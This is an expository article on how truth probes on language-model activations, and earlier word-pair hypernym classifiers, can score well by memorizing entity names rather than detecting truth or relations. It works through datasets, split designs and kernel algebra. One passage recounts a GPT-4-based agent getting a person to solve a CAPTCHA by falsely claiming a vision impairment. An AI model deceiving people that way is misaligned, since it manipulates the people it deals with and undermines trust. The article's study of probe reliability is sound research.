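# Lexical Memorization of Entities and Relations in Probing Classifiers

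## Truth probes and what it means for one to memorize entities

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true or false. Researchers train these probes on simple factual statements, often about cities, companies or word meanings, and then measure their accuracy on other statements. A probe can score well without detecting truth through lexical memorization, in which it learns to associate a particular word in a particular slot with a label, regardless of the other words in the sentence. The term comes from earlier work on classifiers of word pairs such as "cat" and "animal".

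### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors are called activations. In the models discussed here, a token's vector can depend on that token and everything before it. The vector for the full stop in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." can therefore carry information about the whole sentence, including which words it contains, what it is about, and perhaps whether it is true.

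Probing is a way to find out what an activation carries. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's representations, and a truth probe applies the same idea to truth. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind. If h is the activation vector, a linear probe computes

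score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "true" and a score below zero as "false". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and the score measures how far h lies along it, which is why papers refer to "truth directions". Training the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

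Logistic regression finds w by converting the score into a probability and adjusting w and b until the probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) also use a simpler method they call mass-mean probing, in which w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses both methods, along with a linear support vector machine and a small neural network.

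Researchers also have to choose the token at which to read h. They usually choose the last one, and Marks and Tegmark use the punctuation mark that closes the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to this convention. The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" has no truth value until the word "Latvia", and the model may not carry a signal of truth from there to the end of the sentence. The choice of token also matters for memorization, because an activation can reflect the identity of a word more strongly than the truth of the sentence. When Marks and Tegmark read the final word instead of the punctuation, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true.

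Researchers commonly train a probe on a random 80% of the statements and test it on the other 20%, as Marks and Tegmark and *How Context Shapes Truth* both do. Accuracy on the training statements would prove very little, because a linear classifier with d weights and a constant can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). With several thousand weights and a few hundred statements, logistic regression could fit even random labels.

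Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has just learned the task. They studied grammatical properties such as part of speech, which a probe can predict well by memorizing each word's usual label. Testing on held-out statements guards against a probe that has memorized whole sentences, but it guards less well against one that has memorized words, because the same words can appear in the held-out statements.

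### The "cities" statements

The standard example of a statement dataset is Marks and Tegmark's "cities". Every statement follows the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people from the geographical database GeoNames, kept to widely recognized countries, and left out city-states and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Each city appears in one true statement and one false one. The rule for choosing the false country is meant to keep any country's name from appearing mostly with one label. A companion dataset inserts "not" into each statement, which reverses its label.

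Researchers still train on these statements. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, fits its truth probe to four sets of 354 statements each: statements about cities, their negations, statements giving the English translations of Spanish words, and their negations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a larger set of city statements, which includes towns with as few as 30,000 people.

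A statement of this kind has three parts. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", Riga is the subject, "is in" is the relation and Latvia is the object. The subject and object are the entities. The table gives eight city statements, several adapted from examples in these two datasets. Suppose a probe trains on the first four and then labels the other four.

| No. | Statement | Label | Use | Overlap with the training statements |
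|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | True | Training | |
| 2 | The city of Riga is in Latvia. | True | Training | |
| 3 | The city of Hanoi is in Poland. | False | Training | |
| 4 | The city of Chicago is in Canada. | False | Training | |
| 5 | The city of Riga is in Estonia. | False | Test | Subject and relation |
| 6 | The city of Riga is not in Latvia. | False | Test | Subject, object and their pairing |
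| 7 | The city of Mâcon is in France. | True | Test | Relation only |
| 8 | The city of Dhaka has more inhabitants than the city of Bissau. | True | Test | No entity and no relation |

### Four things a probe may have learned

A probe that labels statements 1 to 4 correctly may have learned any of several things, and the training statements alone cannot show which.

The probe may have learned to associate single names with labels. Riga and Tokyo appeared in true statements, Hanoi and Chicago in false ones. This is lexical memorization in the strict sense. The probe can memorize either the city or the country, since Latvia and Poland predict the labels just as well as Riga and Hanoi do. Such a probe labels "Riga is in Estonia" as true because Riga was in a true statement. It would also label "Hanoi is in Canada" as false, which happens to be correct. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes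 the same danger for a set of questions about scientists, with several questions per person: a probe can exploit regularities specific to a person instead of a general signal that an answer is correct. This is made possible by entity leakage, the presence of statements about the same entity in both the training and the test data.

Pair memorization is more specific. The probe has learned to associate the pair Riga and Latvia with the label "true", and it can reuse that label whenever the two names recur together. The label is right for "Riga is a city in Latvia" but wrong for statement 6, where the pair recurs with "not". Pair memorization provides no label for "Riga is in Estonia" because that pair is new, even though the city and the template are familiar.

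A probe can also pick up a regularity that holds for one relation or one template and depends on no particular name. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Within the plain city template, association and truth almost always match, so a probe that tracks association would label statement 7 correctly even if neither Mâcon nor France appeared in its training data. They do not match in "Riga is not in Latvia", which is false although the two names are closely associated, or in statement 8, which is true although Dhaka and Bissau have little to do with each other. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes some probes with this sort of defect. They were trained in early layers on plain statements only, and they label the negated versions backwards, true ones as false and false ones as true.

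The builder of a truth probe hopes to find a signal of truth that the model computes for any statement, whatever its entities, relation or wording. A probe that reads such a signal would classify all eight statements correctly if the model has learned the facts.

These possibilities do not exclude one another, and a simplified picture of the activation shows why. Suppose that h is a sum of five parts:

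h = (subject) + (object) + (this pair) + a·c + τ·t

The first three parts are vectors specific to each name and to their combination. The number a measures how closely the two entities are associated, and c is the direction that encodes this. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and t is the direction that encodes truth. Because the probe is linear, its score is the sum of w's products with each part, plus b. If w points along t, the probe is a pure truth probe. If w also has a large product with the vector for Riga, the probe adds a fixed amount to the score of every statement about Riga, true or false. Real activations need not decompose so neatly, but the decomposition is consistent with how training works. Training finds whatever mixture of these parts fits the labels, and it does not favour t when the names fit them equally well. The practical question is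 therefore usually how much of a probe's score comes from names, rather than whether any of it does.

### The probe's memory and the model's knowledge

The word "memorize" can mislead here because both the language model and the probe can store information. The language model was trained on a great deal of text and may have stored in its weights the fact that Riga is in Latvia. The probe has its own weights, w and b, and may have stored the fact that training statements containing "Riga" had the label "true". Only the probe's memorization of its training labels is a problem. A sound truth probe depends on the model's stored fact, since without it the activation would contain no information about whether the statement is true.

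A thought experiment distinguishes a probe that reads the language model's knowledge from one that has memorized names or pairs of names. Suppose we remove every statement about Riga or Latvia from the probe's training data, retrain the probe on the same language model, and test it on "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The model's knowledge has not changed, so a probe that reads it should still give the same answer, while a probe that relied on memorization would no longer have a basis for its answer. Suppose instead that we keep the statements but reverse their labels. A probe that relies on names will follow the new labels, even though they conflict with the model's own signal, which has not changed.

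The labels complicate this because they come from people and maps, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". An atlas shows that this is false, but the model may never have encountered Bissau in training, in which case it has no knowledge for the probe to read. They also invent places, such as a city of Staakess in a country called Marbate, to create statements that a model is unlikely to have learned anything about. They give these statements a third label, neither true nor false.

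Obscure entities probably encourage memorization as well. If the model has no fact about Bissau, its activation on the Bissau statement still reflects the names, and a probe trained to label that statement "false" has little else to use. Marks and Tegmark used only statements that their models were very likely to understand, which reduces the need to rely on names. But the activations still reflect the names, so a probe could use them even for cities that every model has facts about.

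### Why the difference matters

People build truth probes mostly to use them on statements that nobody has labelled. Marks and Tegmark open with a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent based on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. No training set would have contained that claim with a label. A probe's score on such a claim is evidence about what the model represents only if the probe has found a signal of truth that the model computes for any statement. A probe that has memorized cities instead works as a lookup table for the statements in its training data, and it returns labels that its user already had.

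The probe's score also does not show whether an input resembles the training data. The formula w·h + b returns a number for every activation, and that number can be large even when the activation comes from names that were absent from training. Converting it to a value between 0 and 1 does not help much. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot separate true from false statements in that region of the activation space. A user cannot distinguish these cases from the score.

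A published accuracy figure has the same weakness. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score has no fixed meaning by itself, because simple features of the input may account for part of it. For a truth probe, the simplest such features are the entity names. A probe with 95% accuracy on held-out city statements might do as well on statements about drugs and diseases, or it might fail on cities it was not trained on. To begin to tell which, a reader needs to know which entities appeared in training.

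## How classifiers of word pairs were found to memorize words

Researchers first found lexical memorization in classifiers of word pairs, years before anyone trained truth probes on language models. These classifiers had to decide whether one word names a category that includes the other. A cat is an animal, so "animal" is a hypernym of "cat". The relation matters to software that draws inferences from text, because if a cat is in the garden, an animal is in the garden. Several datasets of the time covered lexical entailment, a broader category that also includes looser relations where one thing implies another, as flu implies fever.

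A word pair (x, y) is like a factual statement with only a subject, x, and an object, y. The relation is the same for every pair, and the label indicates whether it holds between x and y.

### Joining two word vectors

These classifiers took one fixed vector for each word as input, rather than activations. Researchers computed the vector from the contexts in which the word occurs in a large collection of text. In the simplest version, the vector has one entry for each possible context word, and an entry is large when the word occurs near that context word more often than chance would predict. Other versions compress this information into a few hundred numbers. In either case, the vector for "cat" is the same whichever word a dataset pairs it with.

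Words with similar contexts get similar vectors. For vectors x and y of length 1, the product x·y measures their similarity and equals the cosine of the angle between them. Similarity alone is a poor guide to hypernymy because it is the same in both directions, whereas every cat is an animal but not every animal is a cat. It also reflects other kinds of relatedness. *Learning to Distinguish Hypernyms and Co-Hyponyms* (Weeds, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which "cat" is slightly more similar to "dog" than to "animal".

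Researchers therefore began using labelled pairs. In 2012 Baroni and colleagues proposed joining the two words' vectors end to end, so that two vectors of 300 numbers become one of 600, and training a standard classifier on the result. Others trained on the difference between the two vectors. The classifier was often linear, as truth probes usually are. These supervised methods appeared to do better than methods that only compared the two vectors.

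### Signs of memorization in 2014

*Inclusive yet Selective* (Roller, Erk and Boleda, 2014) tested both methods on BLESS, a dataset of 200 concrete nouns such as "van" and "horse", each paired with its hypernyms, other members of its category, its parts and random words. The classifier had to name the relation, and always answering "random" would have been 46% accurate. When the same words could appear in training and test pairs, the classifier of joined vectors was 98% accurate. Roller and colleagues then removed every training pair that shared a word with a test pair, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 76%. The difference method fell only from 90% to 84%. They concluded that the classifier of joined vectors had been memorizing.

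Weeds and colleagues found the same thing with a different method. They replaced every word's vector with 1,000 random numbers. A random vector contains no information about a word's meaning, but it still identifies the word, since "animal" gets the same numbers each time it occurs. On hypernym pairs from BLESS, classifiers with real vectors were over 95% accurate, and classifiers with random vectors did about as well, so the high score required no information about meaning. When the researchers kept test words out of the training pairs, classifiers with random vectors were at most 52% accurate, where guessing would get 50%.

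A classifier using real vectors still reached 75% under the stricter test, so the vectors contained something that applied to new words. But this classifier used only the second word of each pair. The difference method, which used both words, reached 74%, so what the classifiers had learned about new words did not seem to require comparing the two.

### How much the second word's identity explains

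Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, tested how general the problem was. They built nine kinds of word vectors from Wikipedia and combined the vectors of each pair in four ways: joined, subtracted, first word only and second word only. On these they trained logistic regressions and support vector machines, a type of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. They used five datasets:

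- Kotlerman contains nouns with similar contexts, which people labelled by hand.
- BLESS counts hypernym pairs as true and all its other pairs as false.
- Baroni takes true hypernym pairs from the dictionary database WordNet and makes false ones by shuffling the hypernyms.
- Turney covers 79 different relations, each of which counts as entailing or not entailing.
- Levy comes from statements in medical texts.

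Levy and colleagues first ran a names-only baseline. They randomly split each dataset into 70% training, 5% validation and 25% test pairs, and gave a classifier only the identity of the second word in each pair, encoded as a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the given word and a 0 everywhere else. A classifier with this input can only learn how strongly each word is associated with each label. They then added the word vectors to the input and measured the improvement.

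They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are true with the share of true pairs that the classifier accepts. A classifier that accepts every pair can get a respectable-looking F1, which affects how to read their results. Its score is 2P/(N + P), where N is the number of pairs and P is the number of true ones. The third column of the table gives this value for each full dataset.

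| Dataset | Pairs (true pairs) | F1 from accepting every pair | F1, identity of second word | F1, identity plus word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 2,940 (880) | .461 | .346 | .437 |
| BLESS | 14,547 (1,337) | .168 | .960 | .960 |
| Baroni | 2,770 (1,385) | .667 | .638 | .802 |
| Turney | 1,692 (920) | .704 | .644 | .747 |
| Levy | 12,602 (945) | .140 | .302 | .370 |

The result is clearest on BLESS, where the identity of the second word is enough for an F1 of .960 and word vectors add nothing. The true pairs end in a few category words such as "animal", and the false pairs mostly end in other words, so the second word nearly determines the label. In the Baroni dataset, shuffling puts the same hypernyms into true and false pairs. There, using the second word's identity scores lower than labeling every pair true, and word vectors add 16 points.

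Levy and colleagues point out that the improvement is under 10 points on the larger datasets and conclude that memorization accounts for much of the classifiers' success. This conclusion is convincing for BLESS and fairly convincing for the medical dataset, where a classifier given only the second word's identity scores more than twice as high as accepting every pair would. It is less convincing for Kotlerman, where both classifiers score lower than accepting every pair would. The words' identities may still carry information there, since training does not directly optimize F1, but a small gap between two poor classifiers is weak evidence that they succeed for the same reason.

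### New words and mismatched pairs

To rule out memorization, Levy and colleagues divided the vocabulary into training words and test words. They kept a pair only if both of its words were in the same set, which discarded about half of each dataset. They then compared the best supervised method on each dataset with the best classifier that used only the second word's vector, and with cosine similarity, for which they tuned only a threshold.

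| Dataset | Best supervised method | Second word's vector only | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | .408 | .375 | .461 |
| BLESS | .665 | .637 | .197 |
| Baroni | .774 | .663 | .788 |
| Turney | .696 | .649 | .642 |
| Levy | .324 | .324 | .231 |

On four of the five datasets, using the second word alone scores within five points of the best method. The exception is again Baroni, where the second word appears in both kinds of pair, so a classifier needs some information about the match. Cosine similarity does best on both Baroni and Kotlerman, but its Kotlerman score may not reflect any skill, because accepting every pair in the full dataset would give the same score.

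The second word's vector was still useful in this experiment, even though no classifier could have memorized a test word. Levy and colleagues proposed that the classifiers had learned whether the second word, y, is a "prototypical hypernym", a word that typically names a category, and to a lesser extent whether the first word, x, typically names an instance. Such a classifier would wrongly accept banana and animal as well as cat and animal.

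To test this directly, they combined the first words and second words of the true test pairs into new pairs, leaving out any combination that was already among the true ones. Almost all of these new pairs are false. Match error is the share of the new pairs that a classifier accepts, and recall is the share of the true pairs that it accepts. A classifier that checks whether the relation holds between the two words should have high recall and low match error. One that only checks what sort of word each one is should have nearly equal recall and match error.

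They were nearly equal. Across all the datasets and classifiers, the results lay close to the line

match error = 0.935 × recall

so a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would also accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. A few of the new pairs will be true by accident, as when "cat" from one pair meets "mammal" from another. This inflates match error somewhat, but it cannot explain a slope so close to 1 unless nearly all the mismatched pairs were true.

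### What the classifiers learned about category words

Levy and colleagues examined which contexts of the second word the classifiers weighted most heavily. Some were specific to a dataset. In the medical data, where many words imply "symptom", a preceding "psychosomatic" was a strong sign of a true pair. Others were general signs of a category word, such as a preceding "any", "every" or "other" or a following "such" or "including". The last few come from phrases like "animals such as cats" and "cats and other animals", which Marti Hearst used in 1992 to find hypernyms in text.

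*Relations such as Hypernymy* (Roller and Erk, 2016) found a much stronger version of this pattern. Roller and Erk trained a logistic regression on joined vectors, then ranked the vocabulary words by how close they were to the weights learned for the hypernym. If the classifier had only memorized its training words, those words should have been at the top of the list, but few of them were. When Roller and Erk ranked contexts instead, the "such as" construction dominated the list for BLESS and for the medical data.

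A classifier of word pairs can therefore ignore the relation between the words in two ways. It can memorize that pairs containing "animal" were labeled "true", which is lexical memorization in the strict sense and fails on new test words. Or it can learn what category words have in common, which works even for category words that were not in the training data. Splitting the data so that the training and test sets share no words rules out only lexical memorization.

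### Why a linear classifier cannot check the match

The match-error result follows from the form of the classifier. When the input consists of two vectors joined end to end, the weights also divide into two parts, which we can call u and v:

score(x, y) = u·x + v·y + b

Each word contributes a fixed amount, and no term depends on the combination of the two. The difference method has the same form, because w·(y − x) equals w·y − w·x.

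Four pairs are enough to show the consequence. Because each word's contribution is fixed,

score(cat, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(cat, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

Both sides contain the same four contributions in a different order. If the classifier correctly accepts the two pairs on the left, both their scores are above zero, so the sum on the right is also above zero. At least one of the two false pairs on the right must then have a positive score, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. The classifier therefore cannot label all four pairs correctly, whatever its weights or training data.

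Levy and colleagues derive the same limitation from the way a support vector machine works. It scores a new pair (x, y) by comparing it with selected training pairs (x′, y′), using a function K called a kernel. With a linear kernel, the comparison is

- joined vectors: K = x·x′ + y·y′
- difference vectors: K = x·x′ + y·y′ − x·y′ − y·x′

The first formula adds the similarity of the two first words to the similarity of the two second words. The second formula also subtracts the similarities between the first word of one pair and the second word of the other. Neither contains x·y, the similarity of the two words in the new pair, so neither measures whether those words are related. The pair "banana" and "animal" will therefore look much like "cat" and "animal" if "banana" resembles the first words of other true pairs.

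Levy and colleagues extend the argument to polynomial kernels, where it is weaker. Squaring the first formula produces products of entries of x with entries of y, and a suitable weighted sum of those products equals x·y. So a classifier with a quadratic kernel could in principle learn to use similarity. They included quadratic kernels in their experiments and reported no exception to the pattern, which suggests that those classifiers did not learn to do so.

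The same algebra may explain why the 2014 difference method of Roller and colleagues lost so little accuracy on new words. They gave the classifier both the differences and their squares. For vectors of length 1, the squares add up to 2 − 2x·y, so even a linear classifier can use them to take similarity into account. When they left the squares out, accuracy on BLESS fell from 84% to 80%.

*Relational Word Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2019) cites a related failure, an experiment in which both Berlin and Moscow came out as the capital of Germany because their vectors are similar.

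The four-pair argument does not apply directly to truth probes because an activation, unlike two fixed word vectors, can contain a part that depends on the pair or on the truth of the statement. But a probe that relies on the parts specific to each name has the same defect.

### Adding the missing term

If the problem is a missing x·y, the obvious repair is to put it in. Levy and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. One was a Gaussian kernel on the difference vectors, which depends on the distance between two differences and so includes x·y among other terms. The other was a new kernel:

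K = (x·y · x′·y′)^(α/2) · (x·x′ · y·y′)^((1−α)/2)

The first bracket is large when the two words within each pair are similar. The second is large when the first words of the two pairs are similar and so are the second words. The number α sets how much weight each bracket gets.

These kernels lowered the slope from 0.935 to 0.618. A classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would now accept about 49% of the mismatched ones, which is an improvement but still a high error rate. F1 changed less, and not always for the better. Compared with the better of the two linear methods, the new kernel raised F1 from .665 to .687 on BLESS but lowered it from .696 to .641 on Turney. The largest gain was on Baroni, from .769 to .859, where the false pairs are mismatches by design. Levy and colleagues call the overall gain incremental and attribute part of it to the kernels' nonlinearity.

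Similarity shows that two words are related but not how they are related. For example, "cat" is similar to both "dog" and "animal". Levy and colleagues suspected that vectors of single words may not contain the necessary information. When a text says "animals such as cats", the vector for "animal" records that "such" came after the word, and the vector for "cat" records that "such" came before it, but neither records that "animal" and "cat" occurred in the same phrase.

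Roller and Erk had more success by combining several kinds of evidence. They gave a final classifier the similarity of the two words, a score for how strongly each word looked like a hypernym, and the difference between those two scores. They then removed each kind of evidence in turn. On the shuffled Baroni pairs, F1 fell by .099 without the similarity and rose by .008 without the hypernym scores. On BLESS, it fell by .061 without the similarity and by .136 without the hypernym scores. The hypernym scores helped only on BLESS, mainly because the two datasets' compilers chose the false pairs differently.

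### A plant that scores as an animal

Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) give some of the plainest examples in *HyperLex*. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, to what degree one thing is a type of another, and collected at least ten ratings for each of 2,616 word pairs. They then trained linear regressions on joined word vectors to predict the ratings. The table shows some predictions from ordinary least squares and from ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

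| Pair | Human rating | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal, animal | 10.0 | 7.14 | 7.43 |
| plant, animal | 0.13 | 6.95 | 7.39 |
| rib, animal | 0.35 | 6.94 | 7.08 |
| fungus, plant | 4.75 | 7.94 | 7.51 |
| foot, plant | 0.42 | 7.86 | 6.05 |

Any pair that ends in "animal" gets a score of about 7, whether the first word is "mammal", "plant" or "rib". The additive formula predicts this when the second word's contribution is large. Vulić and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the table does not show how common such errors are. They also note that memorization partly explains why the regressions beat plain similarity on a random split, since many test pairs that end in "animal" should score high. On a split with no shared words, almost all the least-squares regressions did not beat plain similarity.

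### HypeNET and the cost of unseen words

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, supplied the missing information from sentences that contain both words. Their system, HypeNET, uses a recurrent neural network to encode the grammatical path that connects the two words in each sentence, such as the path between "parrot" and "bird" in "a parrot is a bird". It averages the encodings of all the paths for a pair and classifies the result. The integrated version also receives the vectors of the two words, so it has evidence about the pair and about each word.

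They compiled 70,679 pairs from WordNet and three other knowledge bases, with four false pairs for each true one. The false pairs are also related, so a system cannot succeed just by detecting relatedness. They tested each method on a random split and on a lexical split, in which the training, validation and test sets share no words. They kept the validation words separate too because model settings chosen on a validation set that shares words with the training set would favor memorization.

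| Method | F1, random split | F1, lexical split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLQS, an unsupervised measure | .589 | .464 | .125 |
| Joined word vectors | .746 | .637 | .109 |
| HypeNET, paths only | .761 | .660 | .101 |
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | .901 | .700 | .201 |

The first row is evidence against reading the last column as the amount of memorization. SLQS estimates how general a word is from the contexts in which it occurs. It uses labelled pairs only to choose a threshold and one other setting, so it has almost no way to memorize words. Its score still fell by more than that of the joined vectors. The lexical split has different test pairs, which may be harder. It also has fewer than half as many training pairs (20,335 instead of 49,475), which further disadvantages the supervised methods.

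Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's drop to over-generalization rather than memorization. On the random split, the network learned specific paths such as "X is Y published", which fits magazines. On the lexical split, it learned only the general path "X is Y", which also matches phrases like "chocolate is a big problem". This explanation is plausible for the version that uses only paths, but less complete for the integrated version, which adds word vectors and lost twice as much. The vectors raised F1 by .140 on the random split but by only .040 on the lexical split, so most of their benefit depended on the training and test sets sharing words. One would expect this if the network used the vectors mainly to recognize particular words and recall how their pairs were labeled in training.

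### Whether a word's prior is legitimate information

Shwartz and colleagues do not think this benefit is necessarily a defect. They argue that, in practice, at least one word in a new pair has usually appeared in the classifier's training data. If "animal" was a hypernym in most of the training pairs that contained it, it has a high "prior probability" of being one in the next pair, and a good classifier should use that. They suspect that pairs of two unseen words are too rare to justify giving up so much training data, but they do not measure how often such pairs occur.

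This is a strong argument for someone who wants to build a taxonomy, because base rates are evidence and ignoring them makes predictions worse. But it assumes that new pairs come from the same sort of source as the training pairs. Shwartz and colleagues only included pairs of words that some knowledge base lists as related and that occur together in text, connected by at least two different grammatical paths. A pair like banana and animal would seldom pass that filter. Without it, a high prior for "animal" leads to errors, as the match-error test shows.

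The argument also concerns whether a classifier is useful, whereas Levy and colleagues asked whether it had learned the relation between two words. A high score that comes from priors is not evidence that it had. The same objection applies when a truth probe is used to test whether a model's activations encode truth.

Even as a practical tool, a truth probe can gain less from priors than HypeNET could. "Animal" is a hypernym of many words, so its prior reflects a fact about the language. No comparable fact about Riga makes statements about it more likely to be true. Truth datasets also often use the same names in true and false statements, which changes how memorizing a name affects the score.

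## When memorized entities raise a truth probe's score and when they lower it

A truth probe usually has more weights than training statements, so it can memorize every statement. This memorization can raise or lower its test score, depending on how labels are assigned to entities in the dataset. In some common dataset designs, a probe that has learned only entity names scores far below chance.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

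In 1965 Cover published a count of the labellings that a linear classifier can reproduce, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points and a classifier with N adjustable numbers. For a probe on activations with d entries, N is d + 1, because the constant b counts as one more weight. There are 2^p ways to label the points true or false. If the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, the classifier can reproduce

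C(p, N) = 2 × [the sum of (p−1 choose i) for i from 0 to N−1]

of these labellings. The proof adds points one at a time. Every labelling that worked for the first p points still works with at least one label for the next point. It works with both labels if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for C(p, N−1) of the labellings. Hence

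C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and the formula follows, starting from a single point with two possible labels.

Dividing by 2^p gives the share of labellings that the classifier can fit. This share equals the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than N heads. When p is at most N, this probability is 1, so the classifier can fit every labelling. When p is 2N, the share is exactly one half, and for large N it drops steeply around that point.

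Activations have 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B and 5,120 in LLaMA-2-13B, two of the models that Marks and Tegmark studied. Their "cities" dataset has about 1,500 statements. If 80% of them (1,200) are used for training, a probe on the larger model has more than four weights per training statement. Ten of their twelve datasets have fewer statements than the larger model has dimensions. The eleventh has 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, and by Cover's formula a probe could still fit about 99% of its possible labellings. Only the twelfth, with 31,960 statements, is so large that a probe almost certainly could not fit a random labelling of it.

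Perfect training accuracy on the city statements is not evidence that the activations encode truth, because a separating plane would exist even if the labels were random, as 37 Steps' *curse of dimensionality* explains.

If the classifier can fit every labelling of p + 1 points, then for any test statement, one perfect fit to the training data classifies it as true and another classifies it as false. The result therefore depends on which perfect fit the training method selects, not on the training labels alone. Marks and Tegmark note that logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin when the data are separable. A wide margin is easiest to get from large components of the activation, and those components may represent names.

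Real activations may not be in general position. If each were only the sum of a city vector and a country vector, 1,500 activations would span fewer than 1,000 dimensions, because the city statements involve about 750 cities and fewer than 200 countries. A probe could not fit some labellings, just as the additive classifiers of word pairs could not accept two true pairs and reject both of their mismatches. But a language model's activations also contain parts specific to the pair or to the truth of the statement, so a probe can probably still fit the labels perfectly.

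### One true and one false statement per city

Now suppose a researcher makes a row-level split, which assigns each statement independently, with 70% going to training and 30% to testing. Each city has one true and one false statement, as in "cities", and the probe has learned only which label each city had in training.

If "The city of Riga is in Estonia" is a test statement, there is a 0.7 probability that its sibling, "The city of Riga is in Latvia", is in the training set. The probe then remembers Riga as true and gets the test statement wrong. There is a 0.3 probability that the sibling is also a test statement. In that case the probe has never seen Riga and guesses. Its expected accuracy is

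0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

The dataset is balanced, with one true and one false statement per city, but this teaches a probe to ignore only some of the cities. About 49% of the cities have both statements in training, so their names don't help predict the label. Another 42% have one statement in training and one in the test set, and 9% have none in training. Any test statement about a city the probe has seen therefore involves a city from the 42%. Each of those cities' names perfectly predicted the label in training, but the test label is always the opposite.

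With a larger training share, the score gets worse. An 80/20 split gives 0.10. If r is the training share and a is the probability that a sibling has the same label as the test statement, the memorizer's expected accuracy is

r × a + (1 − r) × 0.5

Memorization therefore lowers the score when siblings usually disagree, raises it when they usually agree, and has no effect on average when a is one half.

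### Paraphrases, negations and labels that follow the entity

Paraphrases reverse the bias. Suppose the dataset contains both "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is a city in Latvia", and does the same for every other pair, true or false. A probe that has memorized pairs now benefits from the sibling:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Adding paraphrases to make a dataset more varied can make a row-level test easier to pass by memorization. With k wordings per pair and 30% of rows in the test set, the probe guesses only when the other k − 1 wordings are all in the test set too, so its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3^(k−1). A probe with no information about truth therefore scores about 0.96 with three wordings and more than 0.99 with five.

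The same dataset would still lower the score of a probe that memorized cities instead of pairs. Suppose Riga has two wordings of a true statement and two of a false one. For any test statement about Riga, one of the other three has the same label and two have the opposite label. A probe that predicts the majority label it has seen for Riga, and guesses when there is a tie, has an expected accuracy of about 0.22. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the dataset's design and what the probe memorized.

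Negation gives a pair two opposite labels, so a probe that memorizes the pair and ignores "not" again has an expected score of 0.15. It is less certain that a real probe would ignore "not". Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could detect an exclusive or (XOR) of two features, such as whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both, even though the model had no obvious use for it. If activations also encoded the XOR of a pair's identity and the presence of "not", a probe trained on the plain statement could store its label partly in that XOR, which reverses when "not" appears. If the probe relied equally on the pair's identity and the XOR, the two would cancel on the negated statement and the probe would score at chance. Marks found that the simple features varied much more than their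 XORs, which suggests that the pair's identity would usually outweigh the XOR and the score would fall below chance.

In the last kind of dataset, the label depends only on the entity. A researcher might label questions about people by whether the model knows the person, so that every question about an obscure chemist has the label "unknown". A probe that remembers the chemist's name then gives the right answer whenever another question about the same chemist was in training. With two questions per person, the probe's expected score is 0.85, and it rises with more questions exactly as it does for paraphrases. The word-pair dataset BLESS had a similar structure, since pairs ending in "animal" were mostly true.

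| How labels attach to entities | What the probe memorizes | Sibling's label | Expected accuracy, 70/30 | Expected accuracy, 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true and one false statement per city | City | Opposite | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Each pair in two wordings | Pair | Same | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each pair in a statement and its negation | Pair | Opposite | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Label depends only on the entity, two statements each | Entity | Same | 0.85 | 0.90 |

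These figures describe probes that only memorize names. They are useful as limits because a real probe combines memorized names with any truth signal it detects.

### When a name outweighs the truth

The mass-mean probe is the clearest example of how that mixture works. Its weights are a difference of two averages, so the score of a test statement with activation h is, up to a constant scale, a sum over the training statements. Each true training statement adds the dot product of its activation with h, and each false one subtracts it.

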